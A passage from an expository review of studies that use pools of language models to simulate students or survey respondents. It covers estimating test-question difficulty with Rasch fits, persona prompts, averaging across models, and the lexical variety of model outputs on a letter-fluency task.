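The proportions in the 2024 preprint are 36 per cent for GPT-3.5, 3 for Llama 2, 12 for Gemini-Pro, 8 each for Llama 3 and GPT-4, and 6 for Command R Plus, which add up to only 73. The 3 for Llama 2 is probably a misprint for 30, which would bring the total to 100. The text also lists Llama 2 second, after GPT-3.5, which would be odd for the smallest share. And when the researchers mixed these runs half and half with students, the average ability fell to −0.29, which is hard to explain if the mixture contained almost no Llama 2.

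With 30 per cent Llama 2, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 1.02, very close to the students' 0.98, and a mean of about −0.5. With 3 per cent, and the other shares scaled up to make 100 per cent, the standard deviation is only about 0.67. If 30 per cent is the correct figure, as it seems to be, the mixture matched the students' spread because so much of it came from the model whose pattern of difficulties was least like theirs.

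To test the mixtures, the researchers estimated difficulties from several sets of respondents and compared each set of estimates with the one from all the students. The last column in the table gives the root mean square error, a typical distance between the two sets of estimates on the Rasch scale.

| Answers used | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
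| 50 students and their 50 matched runs | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 50 students and 50 resampled runs | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 100 resampled runs, no students | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.90 |

The mixture without students ranked the questions about as well as GPT-3.5 did alone, and its Pearson correlation was lower. Its more human spread of abilities therefore did not make its question difficulties more human. This makes sense because GPT-3.5 already had the questions in the right order but lacked spread in ability, and the model that added most of the spread had no useful information about the order.

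With only 20 questions, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Swapping two questions three places apart in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the rank correlation by 0.014. A correlation of 0.87 has a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.70 to 0.95, which contains both ends of the rise from 0.89 to 0.93 that the paper presents as the best result of mixing people and models.

The errors in the last column are easier to interpret as pass rates. If an average student has an even chance of getting a question right, an error of 0.55 would change the predicted chance to 63 or 37 per cent, and an error of 1.78 would change it to 86 or 14 per cent. A test developer could use the mixture to rank questions by difficulty, but not to decide whether a question is suitable for a particular class.

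#### What 50 students are worth

The comparison with 50 students is harder on the models than it looks. Those 50 were about half of the sample that supplied the benchmark, so their difficulties were partly being compared with themselves. A rough correction is possible if the two halves of the sample have independent errors of the same size. Let *s* be the error variance for one half, relative to the variance of the true difficulties. Then

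$$r_{\text{half, whole}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + s/2}{1 + s}}$$

The observed value of 0.92 gives an *s* of about 0.44. For 50 new students, who had no part in the benchmark, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{new, whole}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+s)(1+s/2)}} \approx 0.75$$

By this estimate, the mixture did as well as 50 new students, and GPT-3.5 did better. The estimate comes from a single split of a small sample, so it could easily be far off. Still, the result is much better than on Eedi, where the best persona prompt did only as well as about six pupils. All 20 algebra questions came from one lesson, and the longer calculations were probably harder for both people and models. Eedi covers a wider range of topics, which leaves more ways for models and pupils to differ.

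The mixture is also less practical than GPT-3.5, because its shares came from human answers to the same questions. A researcher who has those 50 people's answers can estimate the questions' difficulties directly from them. The method would save work if shares learned on one test also worked on another, but Liu and colleagues did not test that. Adding each student's closest match to the sample did not help either, perhaps because a run that resembles a student mostly repeats what the student's answers already show.

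Later papers cite these results with some caution. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions potential benefits, but also notes the models' narrow range of abilities and that the results depend on how the simulated answers are added. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites a larger Brazilian study, in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national examination.

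A six-model pool built the same way from today's leading models would probably not work, because they make too few mistakes. A new pool would need deliberately weak members, and suitable ones are hard to find. When Srivatsa and colleagues compared 11 models with American pupils on 489 mathematics and reading questions, some weaker models scored near the pupils' average, but more or less by accident. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across both subjects and all grades.

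### Sixty-five models matched to individual students

One way to get more weak members is to include many small and old models. Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Students at Various Levels*, collected 65 models, ranging from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-4. They also varied the reasoning instructions and the number of worked examples in the prompts, and added hints written by GPT-4. They tested the models on 206 questions from a university database course, answered by 131 students, and a set of school mathematics questions, answered by 1,194 eighth-graders.

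They first fitted the Rasch model to the students and, separately, to the language models. For each student, they selected up to four language models with the nearest ability and counted the group as right if any member was right. Finally, they fitted the Rasch model to the groups' marks to predict the difficulties.

The rule that one right answer is enough was necessary because the models were weak. On the database questions, the average model got 46 per cent right with hints and the best one 70 per cent, while 100 of the 131 students got more than 75 per cent. But if four models each have a 45 per cent chance of answering correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will be right 91 per cent of the time. When Park and colleagues required a majority instead, their difficulty predictions had much larger errors.

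The method also matches abilities only loosely, because it pairs a student's position among students with a model's position among models. Each Rasch fit has its own zero, so an average student and an average model both have an ability near 0, even if the student gets 80 per cent of the questions right and the model 46.

In both datasets, the distribution of the pool's predicted difficulties resembled the real one, whereas the best conventional predictor, a small language model trained on known difficulties, put most questions in too narrow a range. The pool also sorted questions into six bands of difficulty better than every trained predictor did. Its F1 score, the usual accuracy measure for this task (maximum 1), was 0.32 on the database questions and 0.34 on the mathematics questions, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for the best trained predictor.

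This pool is the clearest case so far of one that got the spread of difficulties about right but their order mostly wrong. On the database questions, its difficulties correlated with the students' at only 0.14. Randomly dropping some of the models and keeping better-performing combinations raised this to 0.23. A simpler version, which needed only the numbers of weak, middling and strong students, reached 0.35, and the best trained predictor reached 0.47.

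Park and colleagues offer another piece of evidence that the groups resembled their students. They wrote each student's marks and each group's marks as a list of ones and zeros and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. It was 0.74 on new questions, compared with 0.63 when a single model replaced each student. Unfortunately this measure is high whenever both lists contain many ones. A student with 80 per cent right and a group with 70 per cent right would have a similarity of about

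$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75$$

even if there were no connection between which questions they got right. So a similarity of 0.74 is weak evidence that the groups failed on the same questions as the students.

The group needed many models because, as the researchers found in two smaller experiments, changing a model's settings or instructions did little to vary its answers. GPT-4 gave the same answers to 12 database questions at all 21 sampling temperatures they tried between 0 and 2. Telling a model to act as a low, middling or high performer also made little difference. But using many models was expensive. The researchers estimated that computing for the database test cost about 3,000 dollars, compared with 3,250 dollars to collect similar answers from people online.

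### Ten models each play a whole class

Role-play worked much better in *Take Out Your Calculators*, by Christabel Acquaye and three colleagues at the University of Maryland. They used 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American government test taken in grades 4, 8 and 12. NAEP publishes the percentage of pupils who got each question right, based on large national samples.

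The experiment used ten open models, five from Google's Gemma family, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two Llama models. When they solved the questions without playing pupils, they got between 56 and 93 per cent right. Each model simulated a class of 300 pupils. The prompt assigned every simulated pupil one of NAEP's four official levels and described what pupils at that level can do. In each class, 25 per cent were "below basic", 35 per cent "basic", 25 per cent "proficient" and 15 per cent "advanced".

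The algebra experiment was meant to get weak students from weak models and strong students from strong ones. Here, every model plays both kinds of student, and the researchers decide in advance how many of each to include.

The classes predicted difficulty fairly well. For single models, the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real percentages ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. Asking a model directly what percentage of pupils would succeed did much worse, with correlations between about −0.14 and 0.15, even with GPT-4o. Having a model answer as a pupil evidently brings out some information about what pupils find hard that asking it for a percentage does not.

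The best single models at predicting difficulty were Gemmas, and skill at mathematics helped little. Llama 3.3 70B solved 92 per cent of the questions but its correlations were only 0.46 to 0.56, while Gemma 2 27B solved 74 per cent and reached 0.68 to 0.78. But being weak at mathematics was not enough to make a model a good predictor, since the smallest Gemma solved the fewest questions of all and predicted difficulty less well than the larger Gemmas.

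One reason for the differences is that some models do not stay in role. One question asks which expression does not equal 2 × 5 × 8, and the right answer is B, 10 × 16. When playing a below-basic pupil, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that 2 × 5 × 8 is 40 and reasoned towards another option, but then chose B. When playing a proficient pupil, it did the sum correctly and wrote that the answer was A, but again chose B. The reasoning contained mistakes, as the prompt demanded, but they did not affect the mark.

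Details of the prompt unrelated to mathematics also mattered. With Gemma 2 9B and classes of 50, giving the pupils varied first names raised the correlations from 0.57–0.67 to 0.66–0.74. Giving them all the same name barely helped on average, and the result depended on the name. In grade 12, the correlation was 0.48 when everyone was called Eun and 0.77 when everyone was called Inaaya. The researchers do not know why. Varied names may average out the odd effects of individual names.

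### Averaging the classes

Combining models gave the best results. For each question, the researchers averaged the percentage of correct answers in each model's class, first across all ten models and then across three Gemma models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B).

| Pearson correlation with real pass rates | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest single model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
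| Typical single model (mean of the ten) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Best single model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| All ten averaged | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Three Gemmas averaged | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Averaging models cancels only the errors they do not share. The average of all ten had a correlation about 0.11 higher than a typical member's, which helps someone who does not know in advance which model is best. It was roughly level with the best single model, a little ahead in grade 4 and behind in grade 12. The average of the three Gemmas did better than any single model in all three grades, by 0.04 or 0.05.

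The figures for the three Gemmas are probably slightly too high, since the researchers describe them as the top performers and appear to have chosen them using the same questions. The effect should be small, because there were 631 questions and the choice was not perfectly tuned to them. The researchers left out Gemma 3 12B, which had higher correlations than Gemma 2 9B in two of the three grades.

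None of this reproduces a distribution of pupils, because averaging leaves only one number per question. Keeping the 3,000 simulated pupils as separate rows would produce a distribution, but it would give the same pass rates and therefore the same correlations. A correlation of 0.82 between pass rates therefore cannot show whether the simulated pupils resemble real ones.

As an extreme example, suppose every pupil in one class gets a random half of the questions right, while in another class half the pupils get everything right and the other half get everything wrong. The pass rate on every question is about 50 per cent in both classes, but nearly everyone in the first class scores close to half marks and nobody in the second does.

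The four levels in the prompt largely determine the spread of ability in the simulated classes, so that spread would not be evidence for pooling even if it matched the real one. The researchers checked that the models followed the prompt and found that average ability rose with each level, most sharply between "basic" and "proficient". They could not compare individual simulated pupils' answers with real ones because NAEP publishes only totals for each question.

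As with psychometric alignment, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the pass rates are right. The researchers chose correlations because they wanted to rank questions by difficulty, and a good ranking is what matters for choosing which questions to try on real pupils first.

### Right about difficulty, wrong about mistakes

NAEP also publishes how many pupils chose each wrong option, so the Maryland group could check whether the simulated pupils made the same mistakes. They compared the most popular wrong answer in each simulated class with the most popular one among real pupils. The two matched on only about 31 to 47 per cent of questions, depending on the model.

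*Take Out Your Calculators* puts the chance of guessing the most popular wrong answer at 25 per cent for questions with four options and 20 per cent for those with five. These figures are too low, which makes the models look better than they were, because they count the right answer as a possible guess. Choosing at random among only the wrong options gives 33 and 25 per cent, so the worst models did about as well as chance and the best only moderately better.

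A model that ranks questions well by difficulty does not reliably make the same mistakes as students. On grade 4 measurement questions, Gemma 3 27B ranked difficulty better than Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.60, but its most common wrong answer matched the pupils' on only 30 per cent of questions, compared with 52 per cent for Llama. On grade 12 algebra, Gemma did better on both measures. Each comparison uses only a few dozen questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

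Even a matching answer can come from a different mistake. In one grade 4 question, a girl wants a flute that costs 240 dollars and has saved 20 dollars a week for three weeks. Pupils have to work out how many more weeks she needs to save. The answer is 9, and the largest option is 12. A real pupil could easily arrive at 12 by forgetting the money already saved and dividing 240 by 20. Gemma 2 9B's simulated below-basic pupil also chose 12, but it calculated that three times 20 is 50, made further errors, ended up with 160 weeks, and picked the largest option. A teacher would want to respond to those two mistakes quite differently.

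Reading tests show the same weakness in more detail. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared simulated and real choices of wrong answers on 502 reading questions. The correlation was 0.32 for how popular each wrong answer was, but only 0.09 for how strongly it separated weak readers from strong ones. The models therefore poorly predicted which students would choose which wrong answers. This is a serious problem for a model pool, because its weak members are supposed to make the mistakes that weak students make.

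### Back to Eedi

The Maryland group's correlation of only 0.31 on 150 of Eedi's questions came from a single model, Gemma 2 9B, playing 300 pupils. The same model's correlation had been more than twice as high in two of the three NAEP grades and about twice as high in the third. Given two questions, the simulated class identified the harder one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

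This was still slightly better than a text-based predictor trained on real Eedi pass rates, which had a correlation of 0.28, so Eedi's pass rates may be hard for any method to predict. Another possible reason for the gap is that NAEP's questions are public and the models may have seen them in training. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because the models could not state the pass rates when asked, and the pass rates are stored separately from the questions. That argument addresses memorised pass rates but is less convincing about the questions themselves, since a model that has read many discussions of a question may have learned how people get it wrong.

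They ran only one model on Eedi, so it is unclear whether averaging several would have brought the correlation closer to the 0.82 they got for NAEP's oldest pupils.

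## Twenty-one models as a class of examinees

The simulated classes in *Take Out Your Calculators* contained weak pupils because the prompts asked for them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, by Ming Li and five colleagues, instead had 21 models answer as well as they could and treated each as one examinee. The models range from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to GPT-5 from 2025. They took four tests for which records exist of how hard people find each question:

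- 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each with answers from more than 300 medical students
- 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams
- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, an American college admission test
- 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT

For the SAT questions, the human difficulty is only a label (easy, medium or hard).

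### Difficulty from ratings and difficulty from mistakes

The researchers used the models to estimate question difficulty in two ways. They showed each model a question with its right answer and asked how hard it was. They also had the models take the tests without the answers, then fitted the Rasch model to the 21 models' right and wrong answers. Only the Rasch fit pools the models. Each rating comes from a single model, which can rate a question even if it would get it wrong.

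| Rank correlation with human difficulty | Ratings, average model | Ratings, best model | Rasch fit to 21 models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.39 |

The paper concludes that the models' answers match how hard the questions are for people even less well than their ratings do. This is true when the comparison is with the best rater on each test, but the average rater did almost exactly as well as the Rasch fit to the models' answers. That is still a poor result for the pool, because it took answers from 21 models to match the ratings of one average model.

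A model's ratings are also only weakly related to its own mistakes. On average, the models rated a question they had got wrong higher than one they had got right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5 did best, with 67 per cent overall and 73 per cent on the Cambridge test.

### Questions that nearly every model solves

Many of the questions were so easy for the models that their results on them can't be used to judge difficulty. The saturation rate is the share of questions that at least 90 per cent of the models (19 of the 21) solve. The savant rate is the same share among the third of questions that people find hardest. The last column below is calculated from these two rates and assumes that the hardest group is exactly a third of the test. This is only approximate for the SAT, which has three difficulty labels.

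| Test | All questions (saturation rate) | Hardest third for people (savant rate) | Remaining two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 75.6% | 70.4% | 78% |
| Cambridge reading | 35.6% | 22.1% | 42% |
| SAT reading and writing | 45.5% | 25.5% | 56% |
| SAT mathematics | 54.6% | 32.2% | 66% |

Nearly every model solved 70 per cent of the medical questions that people found hardest, and only slightly more of the others. On SAT mathematics, the gap between the hardest questions and the others was about 34 percentage points, so there, at least, the models' success depended on how hard people found the questions.

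An invented example shows why a question that everyone solves carries no information about its difficulty.

| Question | People who solve it | Models that solve it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 21 of 21 |
| B | 75% | 21 of 21 |
| C | 40% | 21 of 21 |
| D | 60% | 14 of 21 |

The models' answers show that D is harder for them than A, B and C, but all 21 models solved those three, so the answers can't show which of them is harder. In the Rasch formula, the chance of 21 right answers keeps rising as the difficulty *b* falls, so no finite value of *b* fits best. The software stops at some very low value and assigns it to all three questions. Adding more models that solve all three would not separate them.

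Questions that one or two models miss are only slightly more informative. When every respondent answers every question, the Rasch difficulty of a question depends only on how many respondents get it right. At least 19 of the 21 models got about 504 of the 667 medical questions right, so those questions share only three difficulty values. One model's mistake is enough to move a question from one value to another.

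Some of those errors may have been refusals or answers in the wrong format rather than mistakes about medicine. GPT-4.1 got 89.5 per cent of the medical questions right, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini got 96.6. The reasoning model o4-mini got 78 per cent, well below the much older GPT-3.5 at 86.8. On a test where most models are nearly perfect, a few such errors can change the estimated difficulties considerably.

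Saturation only partly explains the mismatch. The models' Rasch difficulties matched people's less closely on the Cambridge test, which had the lowest saturation rate, than on SAT mathematics, where more than half the questions were saturated. Even when the models make many mistakes, the order of question difficulty for them only loosely resembles the human one.

The opposite kind of disagreement was rare. Of the third of questions that people find easiest, at most 1.3 per cent on any test were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. But this measure counts only questions that most models got wrong, so it can miss unusual failures by a few weak ones. Llama 2 7B got 23 per cent of the SAT mathematics questions right, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing if all had four options, so its row in the grid is probably close to random noise.

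### A better result from averaging

The study's highest correlation came from averaging the models' ratings, without pooling their answers. The researchers started with the model whose ratings best matched how difficult the questions were for people, then added the others from best to worst, averaging the ratings for each question after each addition. On SAT mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.56 with one model to 0.66 with 14, then fell as they added the weakest seven. On the medical questions, it fell as soon as they added other models to the best one.

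A test developer could not use this procedure on new questions, because choosing the order of the models requires knowing how difficult the questions are for humans. The fall after 14 models also shows that weak models can make an average worse, although a pool needs them to produce a wide spread of answers.

The researchers also averaged four ratings from the same model, one without a role and one each as a weak, average and strong student. This raised GPT-5's mean correlation across the tests from 0.34 to 0.47, and the mean for all models from 0.28 to 0.35. They attribute the gain to noise cancelling out, because whether a single role helped or hurt was more or less unpredictable.

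### Models agree with one another

The models' difficulty ratings agreed more closely with each other than with people. This agreement was strongest among the most capable models, while the weaker ones rated questions more erratically. The researchers call this a "machine consensus". It suggests that replacing the weak models in a pool with better ones could make the pool's difficulty ratings more uniform without making them more human.

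*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger pool, with public test results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six sets of questions, and fitted the Rasch model to each set. The estimated difficulties carried over to Qwen3 models, which were not in the pool and did steadily worse as the estimated difficulty rose. But on most sets, the estimates had little or no positive correlation with human-based measures of difficulty such as school grade.

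Some of those measures are weak evidence of what people find difficult. A question's school grade shows when pupils are supposed to learn the material, not how many get it right, and the length of the answer is an even rougher guide. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another. So the study gives stronger evidence that models share an order of difficulty than that their order is far from the human one. It does show that even with thousands of models, the order does not match the usual human labels.

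Agreement also depends on what the models are asked. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, some of the same researchers had 42 models rate the Cambridge questions for discrimination, or how well a question separates strong readers from weak ones. Each model's ratings had an average correlation of at most about 0.12 with the other models' ratings, and most models' ratings were unrelated to the human discrimination values.

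The same 42 models' answers were more useful than their ratings. For each question, the researchers measured whether the models that got it right also did well on the rest of the test. Across models given no role, this measure correlated at 0.21 with how well the question discriminated among human examinees, after allowing for differences between exam levels. Across four prompts given to one model, the correlation was −0.006. Differences between models therefore carried some information that differences between prompts did not, though a correlation of 0.21 is too low for the models to replace a trial with real readers.

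### Telling strong models to be weak students

Telling the models to do worse, the obvious remedy if they are too good, typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the medical test, Li and colleagues told each model that it was "a weak student with low-level medical proficiency" and then asked it to answer step by step. With this prompt, 12 of the 21 models did slightly better on the medical questions.

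The later study with 42 models, which included GPT-5.5, got much the same result. Scores under the strong-student and weak-student prompts differed by an average of 0.56 percentage points. Only eight models scored lowest as weak students, higher as middling ones and highest as strong ones. If the prompts had no effect, about one in six models, or seven of the 42, would show that order by chance.

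The same instruction can greatly change how models rate difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label 1,338 SAT reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5's F1 score for finding the hard ones rose from 0 without a role to 0.32 in the role of a weak student. But when GPT-5 had to answer SAT reading questions in Li and colleagues' study, the weak-student prompt only changed its accuracy from 97.6 to 97.8 per cent.

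These results seem to conflict with the successful role-play in *Take Out Your Calculators* and, even more, with the fraction test in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. The prompts in the fraction test listed each pupil's skills. On a scale where real pupils average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the pupils simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged −1.36 if they had one of the five skills and 1.46 if they had all five. A strong model can evidently answer badly if the prompt describes what the pupil cannot do.

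The difference is mostly how much the prompt specifies. The label "weak student" does not specify which questions to miss, whereas a pupil who cannot borrow from a whole number will fail particular subtractions. The prompts in the 42-model study were deliberately short, because detailed instructions about errors would build in the expected pattern. That is a fair reason if the aim is to learn what models understand about students. A test developer who only wants good difficulty estimates can use the longer prompt, though listing the necessary skills is much easier for fractions than for medicine.

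More capable models are better at this kind of role-play, though greater capability has a different effect in a pool of models answering without roles. The pupils simulated by Qwen 3.5 27B, a weaker model, ranged only from −0.93 to 0.09 on the same scale, so those with all five skills did no better than average real pupils.

### What newer models do to a pool

The fraction study also ran its eight model configurations without skill lists, asking only for a typical examinee's answers. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before answering.

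| Configuration | Mean ability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (thinking) | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (thinking) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.29 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.56 | 0.23 |
| Pupils | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The study did not pool these configurations, but the law of total variance shows what a pool with equal numbers of runs from each would look like. Its mean would be 0.49, about half a standard deviation above the pupils'. The within-model variance is 0.17 and the between-model variance 0.45, which gives a standard deviation of

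$$\sqrt{0.17 + 0.45} \approx 0.79$$

That spread is fairly wide, but few of the runs would be near the bottom of the class. The weakest configuration averages −0.56 and its runs score almost the same, while about a sixth of a class with bell-shaped scores would fall below −1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 536 runs varied almost as much as the 536 pupils, but they contained only five different sets of answers, compared with the pupils' 267. In 64 per cent of the runs, every answer was correct. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with thinking, whose runs were strong and nearly uniform, the estimated difficulties were on average six units too low on the Rasch scale, an error large enough to turn a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer into 99.8 per cent.

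A Dutch word puzzle shows what happens when models are too weak and when they are too strong. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave 27 configurations 200 puzzles, each with three clues that point to different meanings of one word. Two people attempted every puzzle and solved 49.5 and 61 per cent. Seven others split the set between them and solved 51.5 per cent. Twenty-one configurations scored below the human range, three within it and three above it. The table groups the puzzles by how many of three people solved each one.

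| Puzzles solved | Overall | By nobody | By one person | By two people | By all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 21% | 33% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum reasoning) | 89% | 73% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

GPT-4.1's overall score is close to people's, and its success rate also varies the most with how hard people find the puzzles. The rate rises by about 48 points from the hardest group of puzzles to the easiest, compared with 23 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Mistral 7B. The strongest model solves most of the puzzles that all three people failed, and the weakest fails nearly all puzzles, so their results reveal little about which puzzles people find hard.

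Weak models also make mistakes that people do not. Van Noord and Voors classified the wrong answers of Fietje 2, a small Dutch model, and those of the better of the two people who attempted every puzzle. Of Fietje's 188 wrong answers, 41 repeated part of a clue and 21 fitted none of the clues. The person made neither kind of mistake, but left blank 47 of the 79 puzzles they missed. Like Llama 2 in the algebra pool, Fietje would add low scores without resembling a weak human respondent.

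Newer models also rate questions as easier. When Wang and colleagues asked models without assigned roles to rate 217 SAT questions, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 labelled 43 per cent of the hard ones as hard. GPT-5 labelled none of them hard, and GPT-5.4 fewer than 5 per cent. The models' rankings of the questions by difficulty worsened less, with rank correlations of 0.60 for GPT-4.1, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), Xiong, Walker and Jiang gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a guide based on real difficulties. The models then used more of the difficulty scale, but their rankings did not consistently improve.

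The probability a strong model assigns to the right answer gives more information than a mark of right or wrong. A model that gives the right option a probability of 99 per cent and one that gives it 55 per cent are both marked correct, but the second was close to a mistake. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, measured these probabilities for 13 open models on the same USMLE questions and on an examination for physician assistants. For USMLE, the best model's probabilities correlated with human difficulty at 0.33, while the best correlation from right and wrong marks was 0.27. For the other examination, the figures were 0.39 and 0.27.

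Mid-range models were again the most informative. Mistral Small 3.1 was best on USMLE and Llama 3.1 70B on the other examination, while the older Mistral 7B reached only 0.13 and 0.16. GPT-OSS 120B, a larger reasoning model, reached 0.02 and 0.06. Even a typical single model's right and wrong marks correlated with USMLE difficulty at about 0.15, slightly more than the Rasch fit to Li and colleagues' 21 models. The comparison is rough because it uses 466 of the 667 questions and a different prompt. Models without a reasoning mode had to answer with a single letter, which may have led to more useful mistakes than working step by step. Xiong and colleagues did not pool the 13 models' probabilities, so it is unknown whether pooling them would match human difficulty better than pooling only the marks.

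## Word lists and creative tasks: many models, few distinct answers

Strong models answer a mathematics question alike because it has one right answer. Word lists and creative tasks allow many answers, so a pool of strong models could in principle vary as much as people do. Researchers can easily measure this variety by counting the different answers given by the models and by people.

### One minute of words beginning with F

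Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* and added newer models in 2026. They used letter fluency, a standard psychological task in which people have one minute to name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. *Subcategory vs category fluency* (Rofes, van Dijk and Zemla, 2026) describes it as one of the two most common fluency tasks, along with naming members of a category, such as animals. The paper also summarises an earlier animal-naming study in which people produced more distinct words than language models did, even though the models played people in 30 occupations.

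The human data came from 106 native English speakers on Mechanical Turk, who said words beginning with F aloud. Proper nouns, numbers and variants of the same word (fish, fishing) did not count. After corrections, participants averaged 16.9 words, with a standard deviation of 4.8.

Qiu and colleagues tested 34 models in 45 configurations, because some models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or adjust. They ran each configuration 106 times, once for each person. The prompt gave that person's age, highest degree and number of correct words, and told the model to answer as that person might. Without the word count, the models listed far too many words. Because the prompt supplied the scores, the models' scores spread out like people's by design, and the experiment tests only which words the models choose.

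Twelve configurations still missed the word counts by more than 10 per cent of the human average. GPT-4 Turbo was the worst, producing about 57 words too many per list. Of the other 33 configurations, 21 never missed any person's count by more than five words, and the comparisons of single models use these 21.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct words across a group's lists. Dividing it by the total number of words gives the type-to-token ratio. This ratio falls as a group grows, because later respondents mostly repeat common words, so only groups of similar size can be compared fairly. Here every group gave about 1,790 words. Qiu and colleagues also counted the words that only one participant gave.

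| Respondents | Distinct words | Type-to-token ratio | Words from one participant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 | 0.27 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (most varied) | 226 | 0.13 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 0.11 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 0.09 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (median of the 21) | 110 | 0.06 | 32 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, reasoning (least varied) | 62 | 0.03 | 8 |

Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave fewer than half as many distinct words as people did. The median configuration gave fewer than a quarter as many, and repeated each word an average of 16 times across the 106 lists, compared with about four times for people.

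The last column also shows how many new words more respondents would add. A standard estimate of the chance that the next word will be new is the number of words seen only once divided by the total number of words. For people this is 201/1,790, or 11 per cent, so a 107th person giving 17 words would add about two that nobody had said before. Another run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would add about 0.7 new words, and Grok would need about 13 more runs to add one.

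The fourth measure is the Zipf exponent. In many collections of words, the frequency *f* of a word falls with its rank *r* in the list of most common words, roughly as

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

A larger exponent α means that the few most common words make up more of the total. The exponent was 0.89 for people and between 1.19 and 1.53 for the 11 configurations with at least 100 distinct words. The hundredth most common word comes up about 13 per cent as often as the tenth when the exponent is 0.89, and about 3 per cent as often when it is 1.53. People's most common word was "fun", but only 34 of the 106 people said it.

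Claude 3.7 Sonnet and people both favoured common words that children learn early, with nearly the same correlations (0.54 and 0.55 for how common a word is). Of the model's 226 words, 197 also appeared in people's lists, but it missed the other 279 words that people gave.

People and Claude also grouped the shared words differently. Qiu and colleagues measured how often each pair of the 197 words appeared in the same list, and the human and Claude patterns correlated at only 0.22. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because each human word came from only about four people on average. There is also no comparison between two halves of the human sample to show how high the correlation could have been.

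### A different model for each participant

Qiu and colleagues then built a model pool. For each of the 106 participants, they drew one output at random from the 33 configurations that had kept to the word counts, excluding any run more than five words off. This left 29 to 33 eligible outputs per participant. They repeated the draw 1,000 times.

The pools averaged 179 distinct words, and the most varied of the thousand pools had 214. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone had 226, more than any pool. The average Zipf exponent was 1.29, well above the human 0.89.

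The average pool produced more distinct words than 19 of the 21 single configurations, and over 60 per cent more than the median configuration. A researcher who does not know in advance which model is best would therefore gain from mixing them, as with the averaged classes in *Take Out Your Calculators*. But the pool still produced only 38 per cent as many distinct words as people did.

The pool fell below its best member partly because it diluted that member's contribution. With 33 configurations and 106 places, each configuration supplies about three lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 106 lists to reach 226 different words, and three lists contain at most about 50 words, most of them common. Less varied models fill nearly all the other places. A pool of only the two or three most varied models might have done better, but Qiu and colleagues did not try one.

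The other reason is that the models mostly use the same words. Qiu and colleagues measured this with the overlap coefficient, which is the number of words that two vocabularies share, divided by the size of the smaller one:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Suppose that, over all its runs, model A gives eight words and model B gives four.

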